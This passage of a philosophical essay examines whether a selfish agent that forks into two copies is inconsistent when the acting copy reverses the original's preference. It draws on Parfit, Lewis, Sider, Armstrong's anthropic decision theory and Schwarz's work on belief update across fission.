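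When the chooser takes A, it likewise passes up a chance to look like someone who keeps to its plans, so we may think it irrational even if it isn't. Doody warns against fully trusting such reactions when the agent is supposed to care only about money. The same caution seems to apply to Wei Dai's egoist, which cares only about its own pleasure.

### Whether a rule across time must cross the fork

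Suppose the critics are right that people should generally keep to their plans. Whether this applies to the chooser depends on how the person who plans must be related to the person who acts. If they must be the same person, we need to know who survives a fork. If they must be linked by the causal and psychological continuity that Podgorski relies on, both successors have that link.

Branching doesn't by itself prevent a rule about earlier attitudes from applying. Each successor has only one predecessor, so both could keep the egoist's preference for B without contradiction. Hedden notes that such rules have more trouble when two people merge, because the resulting person would have to conform to two sets of earlier attitudes. However, a rule requiring people to adopt their later selves' preferences would fail after a fork, because the egoist would have to prefer A, as the chooser will, and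 B, as the other successor will.

A critic of Hedden who wants to excuse the chooser has to explain why the rule stops applying at the fork. Forking can't cancel every earlier plan. Suppose the egoist was halfway through a course of antibiotics, and both successors still have the infection. If people should generally finish what they planned, it would be odd for one successor to be free to skip the remaining pills just because the other exists.

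The critic can do better by asking why plans deserve respect. If the reason is that they help a life go well as a whole, as Lenman's remarks suggest, the chooser should respect plans that serve its own life. The plan to take the antibiotics does this, but the plan to choose B doesn't, because a life made up of the egoist's past and the chooser's future contains 1 more unit of pleasure if the chooser takes A. The hyperbolic discounter can't use this defence, because waiting for the 15 units would add 5 to the only life she has. The critic can therefore fault the discounter and excuse the chooser without making an exception for copies.

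Other reasons for respecting plans would make the rule apply after the fork too. Perhaps a plan binds whoever continues the thinking that produced it. Both successors remember deciding on B, so the plan would bind the chooser as firmly as it would bind someone who had never forked. But the chooser would then have to give up the only pleasure available to it, simply because it remembers planning to.

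## Whom the selfish agent cares about before the fork

All three views of the case start from an egoist that prefers B. Wei Dai's egoist prefers B because it regards both successors as its own future, but a selfish agent need not see them that way. Before the fork, a selfish agent wants as much pleasure as possible for "me, later", and after the fork two people will fit that description. Whether its preference reverses depends on which of them it cares about and how it combines their pleasures.

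### Four readings of "me, later"

The egoist could add up its successors' pleasures or average them. Averaging gives the same figures as assuming it has an equal chance of becoming either successor. It could also care only about the chooser, or only about the other successor.

| What the egoist counts | Value of A = (1, 0) | Value of B = (0, 2) | Egoist prefers | Successor who disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
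| The sum | 1 | 2 | B | The chooser |
| The average, or an equal chance of being each | ½ | 1 | B | The chooser |
| The chooser's pleasure only | 1 | 0 | A | The other successor |
| The other successor's pleasure only | 0 | 2 | B | The chooser |

The chooser always prefers A and the other successor always prefers B, so one of them will disagree with the egoist whichever option the egoist favours. If the egoist cares only about the chooser, it plans A and the chooser takes A, so the plan passes both of Schwarz's tests. The other successor disagrees with the plan but cannot abandon it, because only the chooser acts.

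The egoist could also care about both successors unequally. If the chooser's pleasure has weight *w* and the other's has weight 1 − *w*, A is worth *w* and B is worth 2(1 − *w*). The egoist then prefers A only if it cares more than twice as much about the chooser as about the other (*w* > 2/3). It could also care about neither, perhaps because it expects to cease to exist at the fork. Both options are then worth 0 to it, so the chooser's preference for A breaks a tie and does not reverse an earlier preference.

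### A stake in both successors

Derek Parfit gave the best-known reason for counting both copies. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, he describes a division as involving three people, the original and two others. The two others are distinct people, so they can't both be the original. Yet the original's relation to each of them contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, so Parfit concludes that identity is not what matters.

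Parfit thinks mental continuity and connectedness are what matter, and he calls them the R-relation. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as those between an experience and the memory of it, or between an intention and the act that carries it out. Continuity is an overlapping chain of such links, with enough of them at every step. Parfit (1993) points out that the original is continuous with both successors, although the successors are not continuous with each other.

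A selfish agent that cares about whoever will be R-related to it will favour B before the fork and A afterwards. The R-relation also gives defenders of the fixed preference a reason for the other successor's weight to fall from 1 to 0 at the fork. After that point, the chooser will never remember the other's pleasure, and its intentions don't control the other's actions.

Connectedness comes in degrees, and Parfit thinks that it can't be irrational to care less about a future self to whom one is less connected. A fork, in the sense used here, leaves both successors with the same memories, so the egoist has no such reason to favour either. The egoist might have one if the machine were faulty. Suppose the other successor had only 40 per cent as many links to the egoist as the chooser had, and the egoist weighted their pleasures in proportion. B would then be worth 0.8 and A would be worth 1,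 so both the egoist and the chooser would prefer A.

### Adding up or averaging

Adding and averaging rank the options the same way whenever every option leads to the same number of successors. They can disagree when the agent's choice affects that number, and each then gives an awkward result.

*Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics* (Noonan 2023) discusses a case from the philosopher Jacob Ross. Clive has known nothing but torture. One operation will leave a single successor, who faces ten more years of it. Another will split Clive in two, and a coin toss will decide which successor faces ten years and which faces nine. If Clive averages his successors' years of torture, he expects ten years from the first operation and nine and a half from the second, so he should choose to split. But preferring an outcome with a second victim seems absurd. Adding the years avoids this result,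 since the totals are 10 years for the first operation and 19 for the second.

Adding up the wellbeing of everyone who results from a split can cause problems even when their lives are good. In *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, Briggs and Nolan ask what it is rational to do when one is about to split, but their arguments concern impersonal morality, which gives no special weight to the agent's own future. They imagine a dying patient and a machine that splits people without lengthening their lives. The machine also causes chronic pain, so each resulting person is only a little more than half as well off as the unsplit patient would have been. Someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing must approve of the split, and then of further splits, although everyone ends up worse off than if the machine had not been used.

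A selfish agent who adds up its successors' pleasures faces the same problem. If it can have 10 units of pleasure by staying whole, or leave two successors with 6 each, it must split, because the total is then 12. If each successor can split again into two people with 3.6 units each, the total rises to 14.4. It is hard to believe that splitting again and again like this is in the agent's self-interest.

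Neither problem affects the reversal in Wei Dai's case, because there are two successors whatever the chooser does. However, the idea that the egoist has an equal chance of being each successor needs a justification beyond arithmetic, because the egoist already knows what will happen to both.

In *Asymmetric personal identity*, Sider (2018) imagines a woman who has often entered a fission chamber. Each time, one successor wakes in a red room and the other in a blue one. The woman remembers waking in a red room about half the time. Sider thinks she can reasonably be 50 per cent confident of waking in a red room next time, even though she knows that one successor will.

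Sider's own theory makes the woman's uncertainty puzzling. On that theory, a person is a brief stage, and "I will wake in a red room" is true if a suitably related later stage wakes in one. She should therefore be certain both that she will wake in a red room and that she will wake in a blue one. To allow for her uncertainty, Sider proposes a separate first-person attitude to one's own future, called future-ascription, which she can hold to degree one half.

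He argues that this attitude would be useful. Suppose a man is about to split into three, with two successors waking in a cold room and one in a hot room. Future-ascription gives him a two-in-three chance of being cold, so he dresses warmly. If he relied only on his certainties, that he would be cold and that he would be hot, he wouldn't know what to wear.

The egoist is similarly certain both that it will have 2 units under B and that it will have none, and it can't rank B against A from these certainties alone. With future-ascription, it can value A at one half and B at 1, at least until it learns its role. But Sider claims only that such uncertainty is permissible, so an egoist could reasonably lack it.

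### Two people with one thought

Philosophers still dispute Parfit's argument that identity doesn't matter. Eric Olson objected that it conflicts with Parfit's own views about what exists, and Noonan concluded that the argument must therefore fail. Muñoz-Corcuera (2024) defends the argument against Noonan in *Is What Matters Present in a Fission Scenario*.

David Lewis hoped to agree with Parfit about the R-relation and still hold that identity matters. Lewis (1983) argues in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* that two people exist all along. Before the fork they share all their stages, as two bus routes can share a stretch of road. For any two R-related stages, at least one person has both, so the R-relation never holds without identity.

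Parfit objected that, before the division, each person's current stage is R-related to later stages of the other person. If the R-relation is what matters in survival, those later stages give each person what matters, even though the stages belong to somebody else. "But isn't this the wrong person?" he asked. He compared Lewis's account to a claim that East and West Germany were separate nations even before 1945.

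In reply, Lewis supposed that one of the two people dies soon after the division and the other lives on for years. He argued that, before the division, the short-lived person can't have the ordinary desire "let me survive". The shared stage does the thinking for both people, so any desire it has belongs to both. It can't want survival selfishly for one of them and only benevolently for the other. The closest desire available is plural, "let us survive", which has two versions:

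- **Weak:** let at least one of us survive.
- **Strong:** let all of us survive.

Lewis thinks the weak version is closer to what people want, because the long-lived person has what matters in survival even though the strong desire, which he shares, goes unsatisfied. As a test, Lewis borrows a form of insurance from Justin Leiber's *Beyond Rejection*. A company records your mind from time to time, and if you die in an accident, it plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. On Lewis's account, the person who dies in the accident doesn't survive, but somebody who shared that person's earlier stages does. If you would be fairly content with this insurance, your desire to survive is mainly the weak one.

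These desires concern survival, which is all or nothing, so they must be extended to cover A and B, which involve amounts of pleasure. With a natural counterpart of the weak desire, the egoist ranks outcomes by the better-off successor, so A has a value of 1 and B a value of 2. With a counterpart of the strong desire, the egoist ranks outcomes by the worse-off successor, who gets nothing either way, so the egoist is indifferent between A and B.

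After the fork, the chooser can think about itself alone, which Noonan describes as gaining a capacity for singular first-person thought that neither person had before. This makes it harder to say that one preference stays fixed, because the egoist wanted pleasure for "us" before the fork and the chooser wants it for "me" afterwards.

On Lewis's theory of desire, the chooser's desire need not change at the fork. Lewis suggests that the shared stage wants to be such that *some* person it belongs to survives. A later stage of the chooser can have the same desire, but that stage belongs to only one person. If the desire is extended from survival to pleasure, it favours B before the fork and A afterwards.

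Lewis's account also helps the critic who sees a real inconsistency. The standard tests assume that one agent made both rankings, but on Parfit's account the egoist and the chooser are different people. On Lewis's account, the person who becomes the chooser existed before the fork and shared the desire for B, so one person goes from preferring B to preferring A. But this person always stood to gain more from A, and preferred B earlier only because it couldn't yet want anything for itself alone.

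Sider discusses a suggestion by Simon Saunders and David Wallace that each person sharing a stage can wonder "Will I wake in a red room?" even though neither can yet use "I" to refer to one person rather than the other. If so, the future chooser could hope for its own pleasure before the fork, without knowing which successor it would be. But Lewis could not accept this suggestion without giving up his reply to Parfit, which depends on there being only one shared thought.

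Lewis's account also raises the question of how to count pleasure that comes before a fork. In another example from Briggs and Nolan, six people are about to share a pie. A first slice would give any of them 32 units of enjoyment, and each further slice would give half as much as the one before. One of them will split into a hundred people next week and so, on Lewis's account, is already a hundred people. If she eats the whole pie instead of sharing it equally, the other five lose 160 units between them, but a hundred people gain 31 each. Maximising wellbeing would then mean giving her the whole pie. Briggs and Nolan find this unacceptable, and suggest that those who want to maximise wellbeing might measure it across stages instead of counting people.

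The same issue arises for an egoist choosing between 3 units of pleasure before the fork and 2 units for each successor afterwards. The earlier pleasure is worth 6 if we count people but 3 if we count stages, while the later pleasures are worth 4 in total either way. But this doesn't affect the choice between A and B, because all the pleasure there comes after the fork, when each stage belongs to only one person.

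### When looking forward and looking back disagree

Both successors remember being the egoist, but Sider argues that such memories don't always show that the earlier person had a stake in the later one. His example is a version of James Thurber's character Walter Mitty, who daydreams about fighting crime and actually gets up and fights it every night. At night he remembers his days, but during the day he doesn't remember his nights.

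Nighttime Mitty can regret what Daytime Mitty did, so it seems that he *was* Daytime Mitty. But Daytime Mitty gains nothing from the nightly adventures and would think of the crime-fighter as a lucky stranger using his body, so it seems that he *will not be* Nighttime Mitty. Sider's explanation is that memory gives a later person reason to identify with an earlier one, while anticipation, intention and the story one tells of one's own life give an earlier person reason to identify with a later one.

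The successors' memories therefore show only how the fork looks afterwards. The philosopher David Velleman doubts that a person about to split can anticipate either successor's experiences as her own. Since there are two of them, she would have to stipulate which one she was thinking of, and then she would only be imagining that successor's experiences. If he is right, and selfish concern requires anticipation, the egoist has no selfish concern for either successor and no selfish preference for B. The chooser could still truthfully say "I was the egoist", but it would not be going back on anything the egoist selfishly wanted. Sider doubts Velleman's claim because the woman who has been through many fissions does seem able to anticipate waking up.

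### Caring about one successor only

An agent that cares about only one successor could use physical continuity to identify it. Suppose the machine leaves the egoist's body intact and builds a duplicate across the room. If the successor in the original body becomes the chooser, an egoist that cares only about that body's future will favour A, and the chooser will agree. If the duplicate becomes the chooser, the egoist will favour B and the duplicate will take A, but by the egoist's standard the duplicate is a different person. An egoist that cares about psychological continuity has no such reason to prefer one successor, since both have its memories.

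Armstrong draws a related distinction between physical and psychological selfishness, though his two kinds of agent differ in how they regard a duplicate who exists *instead of* them. The coupon case has two possible people, Beauty and Snow White. There is a 1/4 chance that the coin lands heads and only Beauty exists, and a 1/4 chance that it lands heads and only Snow White exists. On tails, both exist. Everyone who exists pays £*x* for a coupon worth £1 on tails.

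- A physically selfish Beauty ignores the world where only Snow White exists, so her expected gain is −*x*/4 + (1 − *x*)/2, which is positive if *x* is below 2/3.
- A psychologically selfish Beauty counts the loss on heads whoever exists, so her expected gain is −*x*/2 + (1 − *x*)/2, which is positive if *x* is below 1/2.

If the coin lands tails, both exist, and neither kind of agent gives any weight to the other's winnings, so either kind would take A after a fork.

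Armstrong says that even a selfish agent must value sufficiently close future versions of itself, or it could hardly count as an agent, but that people can differ on which versions are close enough. He would infer a useful concept of identity from an agent's preferences rather than derive the preferences from a theory of identity. If he is right, discovering who survives a fork cannot settle what a selfish agent wants, and its preferences are incomplete until they specify how it values its successors.

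### A robot that maximises a register

A participant in an online discussion of copying made a similar point about a robot. The robot has a register, H, which goes up or down as events satisfy or frustrate the robot's goals, and it acts to maximise the expected value of H. Copying the robot also copies its memory, including the current value of H. There are then two registers, so "the value of H" no longer specifies a single quantity.

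Suppose H is 100 when the robot forks. Option A leaves the registers at (101, 100) and option B leaves them at (100, 102). A chooser that maximises its own register picks A, which gives it 101 rather than 100. Before the fork, the robot can't apply this rule without knowing which register to use. The sum would favour B, at 202 against 201, as would the average, at 101 against 100.5, but the chooser's register alone would favour A.

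Copying the robot raises the sum from 100 to 200 before anything good has happened, so a robot that maximised the sum would seek out copying for its own sake. A designer who didn't want this would have to tell it to add up only the changes since the fork.

Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, argues that fission reveals an indeterminacy in personal identity that is different from ordinary vagueness and related to one that the philosopher Hartry Field found in Newtonian physics. Field argued that Newton's word "mass" did not refer determinately to either of two quantities that relativity distinguishes. At everyday speeds the two are almost equal, so nobody had needed to choose between them. Similarly, nobody needs to choose between a robot's own register and the sum of its successors' registers while there is only one robot.

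The participant concluded that a robot maximising its own register would go wrong before the fork and so show a predictable time inconsistency. But a preference reversal requires two opposite rankings, and this robot didn't rank A and B before the fork. If its program picks a register arbitrarily and outputs B, the later choice of A reveals a gap in the program but doesn't show that the robot's preferences changed. Similarly, if a woman leaves her piano "to my niece", forgetting that she has two, either niece can claim it without contradicting the will, because the will doesn't specify which one.

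An incomplete preference can still rule some things out, however, just as the will rules out giving the piano to a neighbour. Suppose the egoist hasn't decided between adding and averaging but accepts two conditions:

- Swapping the successors' pleasures makes an outcome neither better nor worse.
- An outcome is better if one successor gets more pleasure and the other gets no less.

By the first condition, (1, 0) is exactly as good as (0, 1), and by the second, (0, 2) is better than (0, 1). So B is better than A, and the same argument works whenever the other successor would get more pleasure under B than the chooser would under A. An egoist that cares equally about both successors therefore definitely prefers B, even if many of its other preferences are unsettled, and the chooser contradicts that preference. An egoist that hasn't decided whether to care about both successors, one or neither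 has no such preference for the chooser to contradict.

Completing the robot's instructions may also bring the reversal back. The participant proposed that the robot maximise the sum or average of H over all copies descended from the state making the decision, and expected it then to choose the same way before and after copying. But after the fork, the chooser's state makes the decision, and the other successor doesn't descend from that state. The chooser would count only its own register and take A. To keep it choosing B, the designer would have to specify descendants of the robot *as it was before the fork*, and the rule would then no longer be purely first-person.

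Most people have never had to decide how they feel about being copied, so their selfishness may be as incomplete as the robot's. But Lewis held that everyone, even those who have never thought about fission, already has the weak desire that at least one of "us" survive, just as people want to avoid tortures too fiendish for them to imagine.

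## Whether learning which copy one is changes information or preferences

Suppose the egoist treats itself as having an even chance of becoming either successor. The chooser later learns which one it is, and people who learn something new often change their choices without being inconsistent. A traveller who planned to fly, for example, may take the train when she hears that the airport has closed. New information might likewise explain why the egoist prefers B and the chooser prefers A.

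Stuart Armstrong thought that learning which copy one is does more than change one's information. His *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (2011) set out how selfish copies should bet, and in the discussion Wei Dai asked what one of them should do after learning where she is.

### A ticket that pays on heads

A machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one person, in Room 1. On tails it creates two, one in Room 1 and one in Room 2. The rooms look the same, and everyone the machine creates is selfish and knows how it works. Experimenters tell one of these people that she is in Room 1 and offer her a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. How much should she pay for it?

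Armstrong answered that it depends on whether she committed herself beforehand. Suppose that, before she knows her room, she considers committing herself to buy the ticket for *x* dollars if she turns out to be in Room 1. On heads she is certain to be there, and she gains 1 − *x*. On tails she has an even chance of being in Room 2, where she pays nothing, so she expects to lose *x*/2. Her expected gain is:

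- ½(1 − *x*) − ½(*x*/2) = ½ − ¾*x*

She should therefore commit herself to buying at any price below 2/3. Once the experimenters tell her that she is in Room 1, she is sure to be the one who pays on tails. Armstrong's calculation becomes:

- ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = ½ − *x*

Now she should buy only if the price is below 1/2. Armstrong explained that the news changes her utility as well as her information. Before the news, she valued the tails world by the average of what happens to its two occupants, but now she values it only by what happens to the occupant of Room 1.

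The gap between the two prices can cost her money. She might agree to pay 65 cents for the ticket if she is in Room 1, learn that she is, and then sell it for 55.

### Keeping her utilities fixed

To find out whether her utility has to change, we can hold it fixed and see what changes when she learns her room. She could be in three positions: heads and Room 1, tails and Room 1, or tails and Room 2. If the occupant of Room 1 buys the ticket, these positions are worth 1 − *x*, −*x* and 0 to whoever is in them. Learning her room doesn't change these values. The only other thing she needs is a probability for each position.

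Armstrong describes two ways of assigning probabilities. Under the self-sampling assumption, the agent gives each world its ordinary probability and then treats herself as a random member of that world's population, so the two tails positions split the tails probability and get 1/4 each. Under the self-indication assumption, she treats herself as a random member of all the people who might exist, so all three positions get 1/3.

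When she learns that she is in Room 1, she rules out the third position. Ordinary conditioning then scales up her probabilities for the other two so that they add up to 1, without changing their ratio.

| Probabilities | Heads, Room 1 | Tails, Room 1 | Tails, Room 2 | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails positions split, before the news | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Tails positions split, after the news | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
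| All positions equal, before the news | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| All positions equal, after the news | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

If the tails positions split the probability, she expects ½(1 − *x*) − ¼*x* before the news and ⅔(1 − *x*) − ⅓*x* after it. Both are zero when *x* is 2/3. If the positions are equally likely, she expects ⅓(1 − *x*) − ⅓*x* before and ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x* after, and both are zero when *x* is 1/2. So the news doesn't change her price under either assumption.

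Armstrong's two prices match different assumptions. In his calculation, heads in Room 1 starts with twice the weight of tails in Room 1 and ends with equal weight. Conditioning can't change that ratio, so he was right that something besides information changes in his model. But the case doesn't require that model, and the ticket reversal comes from how he counts the positions.

Armstrong's later paper suggests why the combination is tempting. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, he writes, it seems right that the probability of heads is 1/2 when Beauty wakes, and also 1/2 once she learns that it is Monday. These intuitions are incompatible under the standard rule for updating. The ticket prices follow from keeping both and treating the mismatch as a change in utility.

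A similar jump appears in the discussion of *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, a reply to Armstrong by the LessWrong user Beluga. There the ticket pays on tails, and on heads the machine puts its one person in one of two cells at random. A commenter calculated that a selfish person who uses the self-sampling assumption would pay up to 1/2 before knowing her cell and up to 2/3 afterwards. The commenter found this strange, since her cell doesn't affect the payoff. With ordinary conditioning, her price stays at 1/2. For each cell, the probability that she is in it and the coin landed heads is 1/4, and the same is true for tails, so heads and tails are still equally likely after she learns her cell. The commenter got 2/3 by giving her tails position the whole tails probability of 1/2 instead of half of it.

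Wei Dai challenged Armstrong with an example without copies. Experimenters toss a coin, tell 99 people how it landed and tell one more person the opposite. If you hear "heads", you should presumably pay up to 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. But somebody hears "heads" however the coin landed. If hearing it only made you stop counting the people who heard "tails", and left the coin at even odds, you would pay no more than 50 cents. Armstrong replied that you must also take into account how much more likely people are to hear "heads" when the coin has landed heads.

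The same correction also gives a price for the ticket, but the price depends on whether we count shares of the population or people. The whole population is in Room 1 on heads and half of it is on tails, so counting shares gives a price of 2/3. If we count people, one person is in Room 1 either way, and the price is 1/2. The two methods agree about the hundred strangers because their number doesn't depend on the coin. Either method is consistent if she uses it both before and after she learns her room.

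### Beliefs that pass through a fork

Wei Dai's egoist exists before the fork, but nobody exists before the coin toss in the ticket case, and this difference gives a reason to prefer one way of assigning the probabilities. In *Belief update across fission*, Schwarz (2015) imagines Fred, who goes to sleep on a planet with two moons called Monday and Tuesday. A machine scans and destroys his body, then recreates him only on Monday if a coin lands heads, or on both moons if it lands tails.

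Fred thinks heads and tails are equally likely when he falls asleep. If each of his three possible successors inherited the full probability of its world, each would get 1/2, and the total would be 3/2. Schwarz instead divides the tails probability between the two tails successors. The probability of heads then starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 when a successor learns that he is on Monday, which matches the 2/3 price for the ticket.

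Schwarz defends the same approach with a larger gamble. You and your friend Pedro fall asleep, and someone tosses a coin that has a 99 per cent chance of landing heads. On heads, a machine splits Pedro into 99 people, and you and they wake in a hundred separate rooms. On tails, the machine splits you into 99 people instead, and Pedro stays whole. You wake and find that you aren't a Pedro.

Waking up without Pedro's memories looks like evidence against heads, because only one person in a hundred is not a Pedro if the coin landed heads, but 99 in a hundred are not if it landed tails. This exactly offsets your initial 99 per cent confidence in heads, since 0.99 × 0.01 equals 0.01 × 0.99, so your confidence falls to 1/2. Schwarz thinks it should stay at 99 per cent, because you knew all along that you would wake up without Pedro's memories. It would be odd to plan to change your mind about a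 coin because of something you already expected. This supports splitting the probability when someone existed before the toss, but it does not settle the ticket case, where people have no earlier beliefs to preserve.

### The same calculation for A and B

In Wei Dai's choice, the egoist is either the chooser or the other successor. With an even chance of being each, it values A at ½ and B at 1. Once it learns that it is the chooser, it values A at 1 and B at 0. Before learning this, it would already have agreed that it would get more from A if it were the chooser.

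So the conditional values stay fixed, as they did for the ticket, but this time the best option changes. This happens whenever the egoist's probability of being the chooser is below 2/3, so switching between two ways of counting positions can't explain the reversal.

### Why the best plan does not stay best

There is a standard proof that new information doesn't upset a good plan. Suppose an agent will learn one of several things. A plan prescribes an act *a*₁ if it learns the first, *a*₂ if it learns the second, and so on. If the probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and *v*₁(*a*₁) is the value of doing *a*₁ in the first case, the plan is worth:

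- *p*₁*v*₁(*a*₁) + *p*₂*v*₂(*a*₂) + …

Each act appears in only one term, so the best plan picks the best act for each case separately. When the agent learns which case it is in, it drops the other terms, and the act it planned is still best.

This proof assumes separability, which means that an act affects only the case in which the agent performs it. For example, a driver may plan to take the bridge if the radio reports that it is clear, and the tunnel otherwise. Taking the bridge on a clear day doesn't affect how long the tunnel would take on a busy day.

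The ticket satisfies this assumption because, if the occupant of Room 1 buys it, the occupant of Room 2 neither pays nor receives anything, so the term for Room 2 is always zero. Wei Dai's choice doesn't satisfy it. The chooser's act *a* is worth ½*u*(*a*, chooser) + ½*u*(*a*, other), and *a* appears in both terms even though the other successor has nothing to decide. When the chooser learns its role, it drops the other successor's term, which favoured B.

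A small change to the ticket produces the same effect. Suppose that if the occupant of Room 1 buys it and the coin has landed tails, the experimenters give $1 to the occupant of Room 2. With the tails probability split, a commitment to buy is now worth ½(1 − *x*) − ¼*x* + ¼, which is positive at any price below $1. After she learns that she is in Room 1, she will pay only $2/3, as before. If the three positions are equally likely, her price falls from $1 to $1/2. In both cases she conditions correctly and her utilities stay fixed. Her price falls because she stops counting the $1 paid to the occupant of Room 2 once she knows that she is not that person.

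Separability can fail for unselfish agents too. In the discussion of Beluga's post, there is a gnome in each of the two cells before the toss. Each gnome wants the humans to have as much money as possible in total, and will advise any human who appears in its cell whether to buy a ticket that costs $*x* and pays $1 on tails. The gnomes reason alike, so they give the same advice. Before the toss, the expected value of advising people to buy is ½(−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*), which is positive if *x* is below 2/3.

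Then a gnome sees a human in its cell. This is twice as likely on tails, so the gnome's probability for tails rises to 2/3. Advising the human to buy is now worth ⅓(−*x*) + ⅔ × 2(1 − *x*), which is positive if *x* is below 4/5. At 75 cents, the gnome should have planned to advise against buying, but now it wants to advise buying, even though its goals haven't changed and it has updated in the ordinary way.

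The gnome forgets the case in which its own cell is empty, which may be a mistake. In that case, the coin landed heads and the other gnome's human loses money by following the same advice. The commenter who worked this out noted that such links between cases are rare, because people who observe different things can usually act differently. Here, though, the gnome in the empty cell has nobody to advise, and the other gnome sees what the first would have seen in its place.

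Wei Dai (2002) had similarly noticed, in a message to a mailing list, that two copies whose choices affect each other need game theory to work out what to do, even if they come from one person and have the same preferences. The 2011 copying case is simpler because only one successor acts, but harder because the two want different things.

### A world that does not exist and a person who does

Wei Dai presented the copying case in the discussion of *Where do selfish values come from?* as a clearer objection than counterfactual mugging. In that problem, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks you for, say, $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails.

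Before the coin toss, a plan to pay $100 on tails has an expected value of $4,950, because you have an equal chance of getting $10,000 on heads or losing $100 on tails. Once the coin lands tails, paying just loses $100. Separability fails because what you would do on tails affects what you get on heads. The best plan changes when you see the coin, although you want money throughout.

People who refuse to pay can say that the heads outcome is no longer relevant. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a LessWrong post on how evidential decision theory should treat evidence about one's own position, argues that once the coin has landed, the world where it landed the other way "simply doesn't exist", so there is no reason to decide as though it might.

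The chooser can't defend taking A this way, because the other successor exists and would feel the 2 units of pleasure under B as vividly as the chooser would feel 1 under A. In ordinary learning, an agent disregards an outcome because it now knows that the outcome won't happen, whereas the chooser disregards the other successor's pleasure because it now knows that somebody else would have it.

So information alone doesn't explain the choice. An agent that cared equally about both successors would receive the same news, "I am the chooser", and still take B. The news matters to the chooser because it is selfish, but this doesn't mean that the news changed its preferences. Suppose a woman sees from a seating plan that the wobbly chair is hers and asks the host to swap it. She would have ignored the chair if it had been a stranger's, but she already cared about her own comfort before she saw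 the plan.

Evidential reasoners can provably keep to the best plan in some problems of this kind if they update only by ruling out worlds in which nobody has their evidence. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* explains that the proof requires them to care about everyone in the same epistemic situation as much as about themselves, and requires that these people, and only these people, act as they do. Selfish successors fail the first condition even before they learn their roles, so the proof does not show how the egoist and the chooser could agree while both remain selfish.

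### Whether the egoist has anything to learn

All this assumes that the egoist can be uncertain which successor it will be. But the egoist knows that it will fork, that both successors will exist and what each will get. It is hard to say what else it could find out.

Schwarz argues that there is nothing for Fred to be uncertain about. Suppose Fred is certain that the machine will recreate him on both moons, Monday and Tuesday. To be uncertain where he will wake, he would have to consider it possible that he will wake only on Monday and also possible that he will wake only on Tuesday, but he knows that neither is true. The philosopher Dilip Ninan has pointed out that Fred can still imagine waking on Monday and not on Tuesday. Schwarz replies that this only shows that Fred can tell two future situations apart. It doesn't show that he lacks information now, and an all-knowing Fred would have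 no further fact to report.

If Schwarz is right, the halves in the egoist's calculation aren't probabilities, and the chooser doesn't resolve a question the egoist had left open. The comparison with the traveller and the closed airport then fails.

The main attempt to show that this uncertainty is possible comes from the philosophy of physics. On the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each on its own branch of the universe, so the observer has a successor on each branch. Critics object that the observer has nothing to be uncertain about. *Branching and Uncertainty* (Saunders and Wallace 2008) proposes interpreting ordinary sentences so that speakers can't tell in advance which branch is theirs, and so are uncertain about the outcome. The proposal draws on Lewis's idea that two people share the same stages before a division.

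Tappenden (2008) argues in *Saunders and Wallace on Everett and Lewis* that one of the proposal's central assumptions looks innocent but needs further support. Schwarz has also questioned whether sharing a stage gives anyone something to wonder about. Your present stage belongs to an object made up of that stage, some past stages of the Eiffel Tower and some future stages of Barack Obama. It also belongs to countless similar objects, but you can't sensibly wonder which of them you are. A person who will wake on Monday is a far more natural object, but the example still shows that a stage can belong to many things without anyone being uncertain which one they are. Schwarz regrets this conclusion, since distinct possibilities before a fork would have simplified his own theory of belief.

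Intuition doesn't settle whether learning which copy one is changes information or preferences. In the comments on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, its author says that a person who gets copied will experience only one copy's stream of experience, although which one is arbitrary, but allows that someone might reasonably deny that there is any fact about which it will be. Armstrong warns that "I expect to see" is hard to distinguish from "I expect someone exactly identical to me to see". An egoist who means the latter should be certain of both successors' experiences. Armstrong adds that our ancestors never met their duplicates, so evolution gave us no reliable sense of what to expect.

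Schwarz shows that the answer makes very little difference to beliefs. One can treat Fred's situation before the fork as two possibilities, each the same world with a different branch marked as his, or as one possibility whose probability is divided between his successors at the fork. If the two possibilities have the same probabilities as the successors' shares, the successors end up with the same beliefs either way.

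The preference interpretation gives the same choices. If the egoist has no uncertainty, the halves can measure how much it cares about each successor, and B is still worth more, at 1 to ½. The reversal then happens because the chooser has stopped caring about someone the egoist cared about, whereas if the halves are probabilities, the other successor's weight falls to zero because the chooser has learned which successor it is. We can't tell from the egoist's behaviour which interpretation is right, since a 50 per cent chance of having 2 units and half-strength concern for someone who will have 2 units both contribute 1 to the value of B.

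### An envelope after the fork

People can be uncertain after a fork even if nobody can be uncertain before one. Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, point out that after the universe has branched but before observers have seen the result, each can wonder which branch they are on.

The copying case can include such a period. Suppose the two successors wake in identical rooms, each with a sealed envelope. One envelope contains a card marked "chooser" and the other a card marked "not chooser". Until it opens its envelope, each successor can sensibly ask which one it is, and the question has an answer.

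A successor that thinks the two roles equally likely values A at ½ and B at 1, so it hopes the chooser will take B. When it opens the envelope and learns that it is the chooser, it prefers A. Its ranking has reversed after the fork, but only its beliefs have changed. If it forgot what the card said, it would hope for B again, whereas a diner who had lost her taste for fish wouldn't regain it by forgetting a fact.

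The successor will hope for B as long as it thinks its chance of being the chooser is below 2/3, so its preference doesn't depend on the even odds, which are open to question. *Against Self-Location* holds that there is no rationally compelling way to assign probabilities that concern only one's own location, and Sebens and Carroll reject the idea that every quantum branch is equally probable.

This reversal also falls short of abandoning a plan. The successor may hope that the chooser takes B and still intend to take A if it turns out to be the chooser, as a stranger waiting for the result of a draw might. The egoist, by contrast, could plan for both successors.

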